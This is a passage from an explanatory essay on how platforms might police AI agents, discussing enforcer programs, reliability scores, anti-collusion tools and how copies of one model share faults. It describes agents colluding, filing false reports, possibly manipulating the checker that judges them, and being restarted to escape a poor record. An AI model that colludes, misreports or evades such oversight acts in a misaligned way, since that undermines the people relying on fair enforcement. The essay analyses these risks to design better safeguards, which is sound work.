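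Willis and colleagues also tested each model's strategies in every mixture of selfish and collective agents, in groups of up to 256. Nobody seems to have run the same test with an enforcement institution added. Running Ye and Steinhardt's environments with 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% bad agents would show whether their reliability score has a tipping point, and where.

### Enforcers from outside

A human society has to recruit its police and judges from its own people or import them, but a platform for AI agents can use a program that has no stake in the outcome, cannot be bribed and applies the same rule every time. This removes the problem of the corrupt leader in the Canadian bribery experiment, provided the agents cannot tamper with the program.

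An enforcer still has to find out what happened. The controller in the collusion experiment could get everything it needed from public data. Ye and Steinhardt's checker saw only what agents did, not their private reasoning, and it looked only when someone filed a report. It was also a much smaller model from the same Qwen family as most of the agents it judged, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. Ye and Steinhardt note that a sophisticated opponent could try to manipulate the checker, which their experiments did not include.

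Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, list the tools that governments use against cartels and ask how each might work on AI agents. Fines become lower scores, debarment becomes exclusion from a market, and rewards for informants become immunity for the first agent that reveals a conspiracy. They think blame is harder to assign among agents than among people. Investigators can trace a cartel to a meeting between executives, but agents may fall into a harmful pattern that none of them planned, in which case any penalty is more or less arbitrary.

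### Copies and clean records

Many of the rules that protect people from unfair punishment assume that people make different mistakes. The rule in Siena required a second punisher, and it blocked most attacks on contributors because few others wanted to join in. If each member of a group of five independently has a 5% chance of wrongly wanting to punish another member, the rule blocks 86% of such attempts. If all five are copies of one model reading the same evidence, they may all make the same mistake, in which case the rule blocks nothing. The same applies to a majority vote or a panel of judges. A platform that wants a second opinion has to get it from a different model, and even then two models trained on similar data may share the same mistake.

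An advantage of identical faults is that a developer who finds one can correct it in every copy. Ye and Steinhardt could measure how their agents would misuse reports before deploying any of them, which no government can do with its citizens. But if most agents are copies of one model, an undiscovered fault could turn most of the population into bad enforcers at once. The share of bad agents might then jump from almost none to nearly all, skipping the levels at which anyone would notice a problem.

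Copying also makes it hard to keep a record of an agent's past conduct. Idowu and colleagues note that an operator can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost, and that nobody has settled how much a model must change before it counts as a new one. An agent with a poor reliability score could therefore be restarted as a newcomer. Under Ye and Steinhardt's escalating penalties, an agent that has filed one false report needs six accurate ones to regain the score of 2/3 that every newcomer starts with. Bracale Syrnikov's team cite a proposal by Tomašev and colleagues (2025) to give agents permanent cryptographic identities. That would help only if the identity belonged to the operator as well as the agent, or if newcomers started with a lower score. A lower starting score would also make honest newcomers less useful as witnesses.
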